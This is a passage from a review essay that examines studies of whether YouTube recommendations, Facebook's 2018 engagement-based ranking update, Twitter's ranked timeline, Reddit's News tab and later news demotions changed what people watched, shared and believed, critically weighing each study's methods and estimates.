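Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had no record of what YouTube had recommended to these people, so they collected recommendations without logging in, between May and July 2019, and simulated users who followed them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated users reached the Alt-right within five steps about once in 25 attempts through recommended channels and about once in 2,000 through recommended videos. The researchers say that their data give little insight into why people moved.

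In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) studied the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In an average month, only about 0.05% of them watched mainly far-right political channels. That percentage fell slightly after 2016, but far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos did not become more common as a YouTube viewing session went on, as they should have if recommendations were leading people to them. About 36% of far-right views came immediately after another YouTube video, compared with 40% of views of left-leaning videos. Links from other sites led to 41% of far-right views, and the YouTube homepage, which also carries recommendations, led to 8%. People who watched mainly far-right channels were also three times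 as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites. The researchers conclude that viewers mostly had these tastes already.

A lack of drift within one sitting does not rule out drift over several months. From one month to the next, about 2% of people who watched mainly "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps with the Intellectual Dark Web, switched to mainly far-right ones. About 6% of far-right viewers moved the other way. But the anti-woke audience was much larger by 2019, so the numbers of people moving each way differed less than the percentages did. People who watched four far-right videos in one session later watched about 30 seconds more of such videos a day than matched viewers who had not. The researchers warn that these people may already have been more interested. They also had no data from phones and, like Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, could not see what YouTube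 had recommended to each person.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to log the YouTube videos that 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the videos recommended beside them. By then YouTube had changed its recommender to reduce borderline content. About 6% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos.

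Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of extremist views, and about half of all extremist views followed a visit to another site. Chen and colleagues counted a rabbit hole when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and accounted for 0.01% of their video visits.

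The definition is strict, and the researchers treat their count as a minimum. A subscription does not rule out the recommender's influence, because someone may have subscribed after an earlier recommendation. Subscribing also affects what YouTube suggests later. In late 2020, YouTube rarely introduced people to extremist channels, but when participants watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos.

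The three studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tens of thousands of commenters can move to the Alt-right while the far-right audience stays the same size, if as many others leave. Most of the moves that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted also happened before YouTube's 2019 change, whereas Chen and colleagues' data come from after it. None of the three studies can rule out that recommendations led many of these viewers to far-right channels before the records began.

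### From viewing to belief

None of these studies shows that a video changed anyone's mind. People watch political videos out of curiosity, to mock them or because they already agree. Comments are somewhat better evidence of agreement. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked 900 comments on the three groups of channels, only five criticised the video. But a supportive comment does not show when its author adopted the view. A person's beliefs can also change without a change in what they watch, for instance if they watch the same channel for years and gradually come to trust it.

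Most participants in Chen and colleagues' study had answered questions about women and Black Americans in 2018, two years before their viewing was recorded. Those who scored higher for hostile sexism in 2018 spent far more time on extremist channels in 2020. The 2020 viewing cannot have caused the 2018 answers, although viewing before 2018 could have. Participants' attitudes also changed little relative to one another, with a correlation between the 2018 and 2020 answers of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. These correlations limit how much more resentful YouTube could have made some people than others in those two years. They would not reveal a shift that affected everyone equally, because it would leave people in the same order.

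In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) linked viewing to a change in attitudes. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to support illegal or violent action for their views on two issues, such as abortion and immigration. The researchers classed people as "more extreme" if their score rose by more than about 1.45 points on either issue. After excluding people with little recorded viewing, they compared 52 who had become more extreme with 286 whose scores had changed less.

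The first group watched videos with 6.8% more anger words and 13% more words expressing grievance than the other group. But the anger in what the first group watched fell by about 30% over the year, while it rose by 11% in the other group. The opposite pattern would be more likely if increasingly angry videos had been pushing people towards extremism.

The classification is also noisy. Chandio and Nithyanand used whichever of a person's two issues showed the larger increase, so someone whose answers happened to rise by one point on abortion and fall by one on immigration would count as having moved one point towards extremism. Random variation in the answers could by itself produce an average "shift" as large as the 0.47 points they report. Some of the 52 people may not have changed their views at all, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to see. But the significance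 tests make differences between the groups look more certain than they are, because they used thousands of videos resampled from these few people's histories.

Even a clear difference would not show that the feed was responsible, because Chandio and Nithyanand had no record of recommendations, and people who were becoming more extreme may have looked for angrier videos. The researchers also tested whether anger in channels' videos predicted anger in what people watched a few days later, or the reverse. For channels popular with the more extreme group, each predicted the other. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation, and news events drove much of the rise and fall in both.

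Larger records of exposure can't show whether beliefs changed unless they also include attitudes. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) collected 193 million posts from the pages and groups that its participants followed. People aged 55 and over followed sources with much more political content than those aged 18 to 24 did. Follow lists show which posts could have reached someone's feed, but not which ones the ranking selected or how the person responded.

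*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a panel study that deals with self-selection more directly. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and randomly encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators for four and a half months during the 2024 election campaign. They surveyed participants three times about their political engagement, policy attitudes and party preferences. However, the experiment tests the influence of the creators rather than that of the feed's ranking.

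## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and its aftermath

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts for all its users. Long records of posting and viewing rarely include a date when feeds changed without users doing anything differently. Several research teams have treated the change as a natural experiment, comparing what people shared, or said in surveys, before and after.

### What Facebook changed, and why

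Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interaction". The update became known as Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said that news people shared and discussed would reach more people, and news they only read would reach fewer.

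Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), which drew on internal documents. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text for 5, and a substantial comment or reshare for 30. Interactions between people who were not friends counted for less. According to Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* (2026), their points were multiplied by 0.3 to 0.5, so a substantial comment from someone who was not a friend would have earned 9 to 15 points.

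Facebook scored posts by newspapers and politicians mainly on the reactions they were likely to get when reshared. According to an internal document quoted by Germano and colleagues, the system predicted whether a user would reshare such a post, and how many likes, comments and replies the reshare would get from the user's friends. Facebook called these later reactions "downstream MSI". The score did not depend on whether the user would like the post. An article could therefore rank high in the feed of someone who hated it, if that person was likely to reshare it and start an argument.

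Facebook presented the update as a way to improve the time people spent on the platform. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, notes that employees have since described a less public motive of reversing a decline in engagement. Shares of news articles rose afterwards.

At the same time, Facebook began showing users fewer posts directly from publishers' pages, including pages they followed, and favouring news sources that users rated as trustworthy in surveys.

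### Complaints from parties and publishers

Hagey and Horwitz also reported that political parties in Europe had complained to Facebook that the new ranking pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, then head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were doing well and that his staff felt under pressure to make worse content.

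If these accounts are right, the update affected users partly by changing what professionals wrote for them. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a different feed would miss this effect, because political parties wouldn't rewrite their posts for so small a group.

The accounts are weak evidence of how large the effect was. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and parties have a reason to blame software for their own negativity. Poland also held local elections in autumn 2018 and European elections in May 2019, and parties tend to be more negative during campaigns. Much better evidence would come from counting attacks in the same parties' posts on Facebook and on another platform, before and after January 2018.

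### How the keenest users could steer the ranking

Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how the update could favour extreme content even though it doesn't mention politics. In the model, people want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an estimate of it, and each article contains one. Both sets of estimates follow a bell curve centred on the truth. People can see which side an article is on before they click, and they mostly click on articles from their own side. They are also more likely to click on articles near the top of the feed.

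After reading an article, some people "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. They do this only if the article is close to their own view, and people with extreme views are more likely to be the highlighting type. In the simplest version, the probability is:

probability = 1 − exp(−*z*² ÷ 2)

Here *z* is the person's distance from the centre in standard deviations (SDs). The probability is 12% at half an SD, 39% at one SD and 86% at two.

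The ranking then orders articles by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

In Germano and colleagues' model, the platform chooses η, the weight of a highlight in an article's score. They interpret the 2018 update as an increase in η. Suppose a moderate article and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, but 10 people highlight the moderate article and 30 highlight the extreme one. Both score 100 if η = 0, but if η = 5, the moderate article scores 150 and the extreme one 250. The extreme article then moves up the feed, where it also attracts clicks from people who would never share it, and these clicks raise its score further.

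In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarization, the gap between what the two sides clicked on, from 1.8 to 2.8. The average distance of clicked articles from the truth, the model's measure of misinformation, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. But when everyone was equally likely to highlight, the same increase in η reduced the two figures to 1.3 and 1.7. The model's prediction therefore depends on extreme people engaging more. Germano and colleagues support this assumption with a 2015 study of 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the ideological extremes accounted for a large share of the political news shared. The study found no such pattern for sport or entertainment.

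The model also assumes that the truth lies near the political centre, so extreme articles are inaccurate by construction. Germano and colleagues show that if the truth lies far from the centre, a higher η can reduce misinformation, because the most engaged users are then the people closest to the truth.

The model holds people's initial views fixed and measures only what they click on, so survey evidence that users became more extreme would go beyond its predictions.

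### Survey answers in Italy and the United States

Germano and colleagues looked for such a change by applying difference-in-differences to two existing surveys. They classed respondents as "non-moderate" based on their self-reported political position.

| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Ipsos, June 2017 to June 2018 | Pew Research Center, six waves from January 2016 to July 2019 |
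| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| Affected group | People who use the internet to form political opinions | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who do not | Users of other social media |
| "Non-moderate" answers | Left, right, extreme left, extreme right | Very liberal, very conservative |
| Non-moderate before the update | 36% | 19% |
| Estimated effect | +4.6 points | +7.2 points |
| Standard error | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |

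The effects are about 0.10 standard deviations in Italy and 0.19 in the United States. Both estimates adjust for characteristics such as age and education, and allow the change after the update to vary with them.

The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. Germano and colleagues use the internet as a stand-in because 60% of the population, and almost 80% of internet users, were on Facebook. Many people in the comparison group must therefore also have had Facebook accounts, which would tend to make the estimate too small. But the estimate also includes any effect of other websites that changed in the same months.

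Affective polarization also rose among Italians who formed their opinions online, relative to the comparison group. In the paper's results, the increase is 0.067 on a scale with an SD of 0.57, or 0.12 SD. The paper also describes the increase as about 0.9 SD, which appears to be a mistake. The American survey waves did not include the questions needed to measure affective polarization.

The Italian polarization measure is a questionable guide to hostility. It uses people's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how likely they are to vote for each party, and calculates how widely the ratings spread around their average, giving larger parties more weight. Suppose three parties have equal support, and an undecided voter rates them 6, 5 and 4 in autumn. By spring the voter has chosen one and rates them 10, 2 and 0. The voter's score rises from 0.8 to 4.3, even if they dislike the other parties no more than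 before.

Italy's general election on 4 March 2018 may have affected people who follow politics online more than it affected others. Before Facebook's update, the two groups' rates of non-moderate answers had moved together. They diverged significantly starting in the third month after the update, around the time of the election.

Germano and colleagues tested this by leaving out January to March 2018 and extending the data to December. The effect on non-moderate answers was then 5.0 points, and the effect on affective polarization rose from 0.067 to 0.080, so the campaign alone is unlikely to explain the results. The test does not rule out an effect of the election itself, because all the remaining observations after the update also come after the vote. The election led to a government of the Five Star Movement, which had built its following online, and the right-wing League. People who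 get their politics online may have reacted to that government differently from other people. Repeating the comparison around Italy's 2013 election, when Facebook made no such change, would help separate the effect of the update from that of the election.

The American comparison has no election in the same month and a better measure of who used Facebook, but its estimates are less certain. Dropping the 2016 waves leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at 7.1 points, but raises its standard error to 4.6, so it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey also has too few waves before the update to show convincingly that the two groups had been moving in parallel.

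Some of the apparent change could come from people joining or leaving Facebook. In March 2018 news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users, and some people quit. If those who quit were mostly moderates, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody's views had changed. All the American data from after the update were collected after the scandal. Pew interviews many of the same people repeatedly, so researchers could check for this effect by following individuals who used Facebook throughout.

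National polls could provide a further check. Most American adults used Facebook, so if the update made 7% of users start describing themselves as very liberal or very conservative, other surveys of political identity should show a clear rise in those answers in 2018.

### More sharing of partisan and less trusted news

Shaw used data from Meta, Facebook's owner, showing how often users in five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, saw and shared each news article on Facebook. He focused on 811,104 articles from 35 large American outlets between January 2017 and January 2019.

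Shaw's explanation uses a theory in which people share an article if they think it is true and expect others to approve. When the platform shows their posts mainly to like-minded friends, they are less likely to be criticised, so they share partisan or doubtful articles more readily. Shaw calls this an "agitation bubble", to distinguish it from a filter bubble. His explanation does not require anyone to become more extreme, or extreme people to be more active.

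To measure the connection between like-minded users, he estimated how many views an article gained in each political group the month after users in another group shared it:

extra views per share = θ − χ × political distance

Shaw measures homophily with χ. A larger χ means that an article's reach falls faster as political distance increases, where distance is 0 for users in the same group and 4 for users at opposite ends. Every monthly estimate of χ after the update was higher than every estimate before it. The average increase was 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, so χ more than tripled, although the paper describes it as roughly doubling.

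Engagement then shifted towards less trusted outlets. Shaw took most of his reliability ratings from a 2017 survey of Americans' trust in news organisations, and used the data to set the cut-off between "reliable" and "unreliable" outlets, which fell at about the level of USA Today. In the year after the update, engagement rose by an average of about 23% for outlets below the cut-off and fell by about 20% for those above it. Three of the least trusted outlets, rated at around the level of Breitbart or Infowars, lost engagement. Shaw excludes them from the "unreliable" group and attributes their losses to the separate change that favoured trusted sources.

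The gap between the two groups of outlets had been stable before the update. Google searches for the outlets and visits to their websites showed no similar change, so a general shift in Americans' taste for news probably does not explain it.

Shaw also found that partisan sharing rose sharply at the time of the update and stayed higher. He measures this as people's greater tendency to share articles from outlets on their own side, after accounting for how often they saw them. He also found that the headlines of shared articles became slightly more divisive, but this result is less certain because he used a language model to score some of the headlines and a second model to predict the scores of the rest.

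Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, followed a wider set of 1,231 news sites until the end of 2020. They found two periods when liberals and conservatives moved further apart in the news they engaged with and the average quality of that news fell. Engagement rose in the first period, which fits the 2018 update, but fell in the second, so the political gap can widen without an overall rise in engagement.

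Fraxanet and colleagues offer changes in Facebook's ranking as context for both shifts, but do not claim to have proved that the changes caused them. They note that Facebook rarely discloses changes in full, and that the timing and details are unclear even to researchers who work with the company. Their data also do not show how many different people were active in each political group, so the gap could have widened because people changed what they read, or because strongly partisan users became more active while others lost interest.

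These results do not independently confirm Shaw's, because both studies use the same Meta dataset. The dataset includes only links that users had publicly shared at least about 100 times. If the update changed how often people shared articles, it could also have changed which articles entered the data, although this should matter less for the large outlets Shaw studied.

### Did the update work only by connecting like-minded people?

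Shaw uses the date of the update as an instrumental variable for like-minded connection, measured by χ. He estimates that a 1% increase in χ widens the engagement gap in favour of less reliable outlets by 0.41% and increases partisan sharing by 0.46%. These estimates are causal only if the update affected engagement and sharing solely through like-minded connection.

Shaw has 18 monthly observations, nine on each side of the update. His estimate is the change in the outcome divided by the change in χ, so it attributes the whole change in the outcome to χ. For partisan sharing, the reported estimate of 0.461 implies a logarithmic change of 0.461 × 1.17 = 0.54, or an increase of about 70%. If half of the 0.54 came from some other part of the update, the true effect of a 1% increase in χ would be only 0.23%. Any other outcome that changed in January 2018 would also produce a nonzero estimate,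 even if like-minded connection had no effect on it.

The update could have affected sharing in at least three other ways. One was through its new system for predicting reshares. If Facebook became better at showing articles to the people most likely to reshare them, the proportion of views that led to a reshare would rise even if nobody felt bolder about sharing. Partisan sharing could rise in the same way, because people are most likely to reshare news that supports their own side. Shaw's adjustment for the number of views does not rule this out, because the update changed which people in each group saw an article. He found that shares per view increased for nearly all the outlets, which better targeting would also explain.

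The update may also have changed what people shared by reducing the number of posts they saw from publishers' pages. Shaw reports that people's feeds did not become more like-minded overall, probably because users saw fewer posts from partisan pages they had chosen to follow. This counts against the idea that more one-sided feeds changed people's views and so made them share differently. But it also shows that the update changed exposure in at least two ways at once, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to connection with like-minded people.

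Publishers may also have changed their articles in response to the update, as Peretti's complaint suggests. Shaw rates each outlet's politics and reliability only once, so if a conservative site began to publish more one-sided stories, he could attribute the extra shares to its readers' behaviour. He leaves it to future research to study how outlets adapt.

Shaw's measure of like-minded connection, χ, can rise just because shares reach more people. Suppose that before the update, a share brought 10 extra views in the sharer's own political group and 6 in the most distant one. Then χ would be 1, since reach falls by 4 views over a distance of 4. If the update doubled the reach of every share, the figures would become 20 and 12, and χ would double to 2, even though the distant group still received 60% as many views as the sharer's own. The update was meant to boost reshares, so some of the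 increase in χ probably reflects their greater reach. Dividing χ by θ would remove this effect.

The change that favoured trusted news sources is less likely to undermine the result on reliability, because it should have helped the more trusted outlets. Without it, the gap would probably have widened further. Shaw's evidence that the update as a whole shifted sharing is therefore fairly strong, but his estimates of how much connections between like-minded people contributed are much less certain.

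### What pages and local parties posted

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* examined posts from the pages and groups its participants followed. It compared the political share of posts after Facebook's January 2018 ranking change with a forecast based on the earlier trend. The share was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so if the forecast share was 18%, the study's average, the first-year share would be about 20.8%.

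The number of political posts hardly changed, so their share must have risen because posts about other things fell. Starting from 18 political posts in every 100, the first-year estimate implies that the other 82 fell to about 69, a drop of 16%.

The researchers suggest that the update filtered out non-political posts that attracted little engagement. Their data cannot show this because the data come from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that listed what public pages had posted, regardless of how many people saw it. A post that the new ranking hid from users' feeds would still be in the data. If the drop is real, pages must have posted less about hobbies, entertainment and other non-political subjects. Page owners may have lost interest when their posts reached fewer people, but the study did not test this.

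The later estimates are especially hard to attribute to the update, because the four years include the 2020 presidential election and the pandemic. The researchers also estimated the effect of an earlier ranking change, in June 2016, over four years. The political share did not rise significantly until after the first two years, when the 2018 update had already taken effect. Both estimates may therefore include the same increase.

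*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local republican parties* (Reuning et al., 2022) found that local Republican parties in the United States began to gain engagement late in 2018. The new ranking rewarded shares and comments, so it could have helped any party whose supporters were keen to share its posts. Timing is again the main difficulty. Shaw's measure of connection rose as soon as Facebook introduced the update, so a gain that began many months later needs an additional explanation. Parties and their supporters may have taken time to learn what the ranking rewarded, or Facebook may have made another, unannounced change.

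The congressional elections of November 2018 could also have caused the rise by mobilising Republicans on Facebook, even without any change to the ranking. Comparing the same parties' engagement on Twitter, or on Facebook around the 2014 elections, would show whether such a rise is normal.

### Expression, belief and a single date

Together, the studies make a good case that the 2018 update changed what people shared. Sharing is a form of expression, but it mostly spreads other people's words. None of these studies examined whether users' own posts became angrier or more partisan.

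The evidence on beliefs is weaker. Shaw's theory assumes that beliefs stay fixed, and his results would look the same if people had only become more willing to show views they already held. This could also explain part of the survey results, since people used to sharing partisan posts may have become more willing to call themselves very conservative or very liberal. Facebook's 2020 trials found no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that the trials were too short, and changed too few people's feeds, to capture the effect of an update that reached everyone.

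The update's wide reach is both the main advantage and the main limitation of these studies. Friends, parties and newspapers could all respond to it, so the studies can measure their responses, but what they posted also reached people in the comparison groups. There was only one such change, and its parts began together, so more data from the same months would not show whether the weight on comments, the prediction of reshares or the cut in publishers' posts was responsible for an effect.

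Experiments that varied each part of the 2018 ranking change separately could show which part increased partisan sharing. Facebook's records might already contain this evidence if the company tested different versions of the ranking on random groups of users before the launch.

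## Ranking changes at Twitter and YouTube, and Facebook's demotion of news

Facebook's 2018 update changed several things for every user at once, so researchers had few clean comparison groups. Other ranking changes affected only one platform, one type of phone or one type of post.

### Twitter's ranked timeline in 2016

In February 2016, Twitter began placing a selection of tweets above the usual chronological timeline, though users could turn this selection off (KRVS, 2016). It made the new timeline the default in mid-March, according to *Twitter's Feed is No Longer Live* (Morris, 2016).

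*The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (Jönköping University, 2024) summarises a study by Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz of how Twitter's switch to algorithmic ranking affected German newspapers. They compared reactions to the newspapers' tweets with reactions to their Facebook posts. A big story should increase reactions on both platforms, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the news. Within 30 days of the switch, likes on Twitter rose by 20% and retweets by 15%. Outlets and topics that were already popular gained the most, and sensational content gained more than quality news.

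The comparison is valid only if reactions on Twitter would otherwise have changed as they did on Facebook. Facebook had added emoji reactions such as "angry" on 24 February 2016. If these replaced some likes, comparing Twitter with Facebook likes alone would exaggerate Twitter's gain. Three German states also held elections on 13 March, and Twitter users may have followed them more closely than Facebook users did.

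Twitter's own tests support the direction of the result. In *Losing control*, Kufluk (2019), writing from inside the company, says months of testing showed that users read and liked more tweets with the ranked timeline. The extra reading could explain the extra likes without any change in taste. If 1,000 people see a tweet and 10 like it, 1,200 people with the same tastes will give it 12 likes, an increase of 20%.

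Twitter's records of the held-out group that Huszár and colleagues studied may offer a better check on Dujeancourt and Garz's findings. Comparing how often that group and users with the ranked feed liked German newspapers' tweets would show how close those findings are to the experimental result.

### Reddit's News tab

In June 2018 Reddit added a News tab to its app for Apple devices but not to its Android app. The tab showed popular posts from selected news communities, without personalising them. *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) compared how posting changed among 19,127 Apple users and 18,274 Android users, after weighting the groups to match on earlier activity. Almost 98% of their posts in these communities were comments, so the study measures whether people wrote something, not only whether they clicked.

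The share of Apple users who posted in the politics communities in a given month rose by 0.69 percentage points, or 19.6%, relative to Android users. The share rose by 0.50 points (17.3%) in technology communities and by 0.21 points (106%, from a low base) in business communities. The tab mostly led more people to post a few times and had less effect on the number of frequent posters.

The approaching American midterm elections could have raised political posting anyway, but Moehring found no such rise in politics communities outside the tab, so the elections probably don't explain the result. The sample is less representative than its size suggests. Reddit does not publish users' devices, so Moehring inferred them from posts in a community about Reddit's mobile app, whose members are probably more enthusiastic than most Reddit users.

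In the politics communities, the share of users who wrote at least one comment with more downvotes than upvotes rose by 36%. Moehring treats these votes as a measure of quality, since Reddit tells users to vote on whether a comment contributes to the discussion. But people also downvote opinions they dislike, so the newcomers may have written worse comments or just disagreed with the regulars.

Users also commented on a wider range of subjects. Moehring measured this with Shannon entropy:

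diversity = −Σ (share of comments in a category × logarithm of that share)

Someone who writes two comments about politics scores 0, and someone who writes one about politics and one about science scores 0.69. The average score rose by 12.0% when measured across news categories and by 8.2% when measured across outlets' political leanings. Part of the increase could come from people commenting more, because a person with one comment always scores 0. Commenting on articles from right-leaning outlets did not rise significantly.

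The result shows that a platform can change what people write about by promoting certain communities. It does not test the filter-bubble hypothesis, because the tab was the same for everyone.

### YouTube's borderline videos

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would stop recommending "borderline" videos and videos that could misinform users in harmful ways. It did not delete them, so people could still find them by searching or following links. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) examined whether people on Twitter and Reddit then shared fewer of these videos.

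Because YouTube did not say which videos it had demoted, Buntain and colleagues followed three sets of likely targets: 6,752 videos that a classifier had labelled as conspiracy content, about 86,000 videos from 80 channels that often made such content, and about 41,000 from the "Alternative Influence Network", a published list of politically extreme channels. They compared these with videos from mainstream news channels.

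The team used an interrupted time series with daily data from October 2018 to May 2019:

log(shares today) = *a* × log(all YouTube links today) + *b* × log(shares yesterday) + *c* × (1 after the announcement, otherwise 0) + *d* × (days since the announcement)

Here *c* captures a sudden jump and *d* a gradual change.

| Videos | Shares on Twitter | Shares on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as conspiracy | Fell by 0.8% a day | Fell by 0.6% a day |
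| Alternative Influence Network | Fell by 0.4% a day | Fell by 0.3% a day |
| Conspiracy channels | No significant change | Jumped by 16% |
| Mainstream news | Rose by 0.2% a day | Jumped by 10%, then rose by 0.1% a day |

A fall of 0.7% a day adds up to about 19% in a month. On 1 February, YouTube removed a feature that automatically tweeted creators' new videos, which caused a separate drop in links on Twitter. The model adjusts for the total number of YouTube links, and the targeted videos also declined on Reddit, so the feature's removal is unlikely to explain the whole result.

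The rise in shares from conspiracy channels suggests that people replaced the demoted videos with similar ones. Buntain and colleagues propose two ways this could happen. YouTube may have recommended milder videos from the same channels instead, or the channels may have deleted their worst videos and made new ones that stayed within the rules. If either happened, demotion would change which videos people share without reducing their interest in conspiracies.

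But the evidence for substitution is weak. Mainstream news also rose sharply on Reddit, and the difference between the two increases is about as large as its standard error, so the conspiracy channels may have gained no more than mainstream news did.

The contrast between conspiracy videos and conspiracy channels could also result from how the researchers behind the classifier built their list of labelled videos. They drew it from the videos YouTube recommended most between October 2018 and February 2020. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could enter the list. Shares of listed videos would then fall even if people shared new conspiracy videos as often as before.

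The Alternative Influence Network avoids this problem because Buntain and colleagues collected its videos by channel. An Australian study found that these channels' share of YouTube's recommendations fell from 7.8% to 0.4% in mid-February, but sharing did not visibly drop until mid-May, a delay that is harder to explain. The model also has no term for a trend before January, so the estimated effect of the announcement could reflect a decline that had already begun.

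Sharing may also be a poor measure of viewing. Buntain and colleagues had no data on views, and a demoted video could keep its audience through subscriptions and searches even if fewer people posted links to it.

### Facebook's demotion of news from 2021 to 2024

In February 2021 Facebook began testing ways to show users less political content. It extended the policy to all users in 2022, tightened it in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. It compared them with about 400,000 posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

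Average reactions per news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. News organisations posted about as often as before. Talaga and colleagues also found that Facebook's American user base and visits to news organisations' own websites stayed fairly stable, which is evidence against a general loss of interest in Facebook or news.

Their estimate is a version of difference-in-differences that uses ratios:

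effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (other pages after ÷ other pages before)

Using the overall changes, this gives 0.22 ÷ 1.78 = 0.12, so reactions to news were 88% lower than if they had risen in proportion to reactions to the other pages.

The method assumes that, without the demotion, reactions to both kinds of page would have changed by the same percentage. Talaga and colleagues tested this on the years before 2021 and found no significant difference in the trends (p = 0.42). With only 21 comparison pages, though, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The pandemic may also have affected the two kinds of page differently after 2021, as sport and restaurants recovered while the news became less urgent.

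The demotion could have helped the comparison pages, because a feed has limited space and showing less news leaves more room for football and films. If that explains the whole 78% gain, the formula counts the demotion twice, and the true fall in reactions to news is 78%, not 88%.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. The 78% fall is from an average of 2,397 reactions per post between April 2020 and March 2021 to about 520 in 2023 and early 2024. The earlier period included a presidential election and the first year of the pandemic. Measured from the average of 1,551 in the two years before April 2020, the fall is about two-thirds, which is still far larger than the changes Talaga and colleagues found around the 2018 update.

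It is less clear which ranking changes were responsible. The researchers used an algorithm to find dates when reactions shifted, then looked for announcements near those dates. They had identified 399 policy announcements over about nine years, roughly one every eight days, so almost any shift would have had one nearby. *The News Feed is not a Black Box* (McNally and Bastos, 2025) combines public announcements with industry research and leaks in a timeline of Facebook's changes from 2011 to 2020. The research and leaks can help when a company announces a change long after making it, or never announces it.

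The end of the policy in 2025 provides another test. Average reactions to news rose from 633 to 1,193 per post, as expected if the demotion had been holding them down. The rise was limited to outlets rated low or medium for quality. Its estimated start was early December 2024, a month before Meta's announcement, though the margin of error includes the announcement date. Donald Trump was also about to return to the presidency, and the data end less than four weeks after the inauguration. Talaga and colleagues cannot tell whether the new ranking favours weaker outlets or whether these outlets gained from the political news.

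### How newspapers rewrote their posts

The demotion hardly changed how much pages and groups posted about politics. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* found that the pages and groups its participants followed published 0.4 to 0.6% fewer political posts than forecast after 2021, and that political posts' share of all posts did not change significantly.

In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) looked at wording instead, matching print headlines from 11 American newspapers with the Facebook posts that linked to the same articles. Shen scored the slant of each headline and post by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used its phrases, then measured the gap between the two scores. Print headlines are a useful comparison because Facebook's ranking gives editors no reason to change them.

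Facebook announced a further reduction in political content on 19 July 2022. In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap between a print headline and its Facebook post was 0.71 points larger for each extra point of slant in the print headline. In the three weeks after, it was 0.41 points larger. The emotional tone of posts did not change, and Shen found no similar shift around randomly chosen dates. Views per post fell by about 27%, while reactions per view stayed the same, which suggests that views fell because Facebook changed what it showed rather than because readers' tastes changed. Shen argues that editors put less effort into adapting political headlines for Facebook once those posts reached fewer people.

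When a print headline was slanted, moving closer to it could make the post more slanted rather than more neutral. For each point of slant in the print headline, in either direction, the post had 0.34 points of slant before the announcement and 0.62 after it. Demoting political content may therefore have made the wording of some political posts more partisan.

The slant score is also crude. One New York Times post, "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", scores −7.17, or strongly left-leaning. The print version, which has "Dismantling the Care Act" instead of "Repeal the Affordable Care Act", scores 0, though many readers would find "dismantling" more hostile to Republicans. Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of headlines, but six weeks of posts from so few newspapers are limited evidence.

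Shen also built a model in which newspapers choose their slant to win more recommendations. In its simulations, removing the ranking advantage for slant eliminates about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. That figure depends on what the model assumes about editors' motives, and the July announcement provides only a partial test of those assumptions.

### Ranking changes at X under Elon Musk

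Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) reports that retweets of contentious users' posts then rose by 70% and likes by 14%, compared with 28% and 4% for a comparison group. Relative to the comparison group, the contentious users' retweets rose by about a third (1.70 ÷ 1.28 = 1.33). But Musk also changed Twitter's staff, moderation and reputation. The contentious users' supporters may have become more active because they welcomed the purchase, even if the ranking stayed the same.

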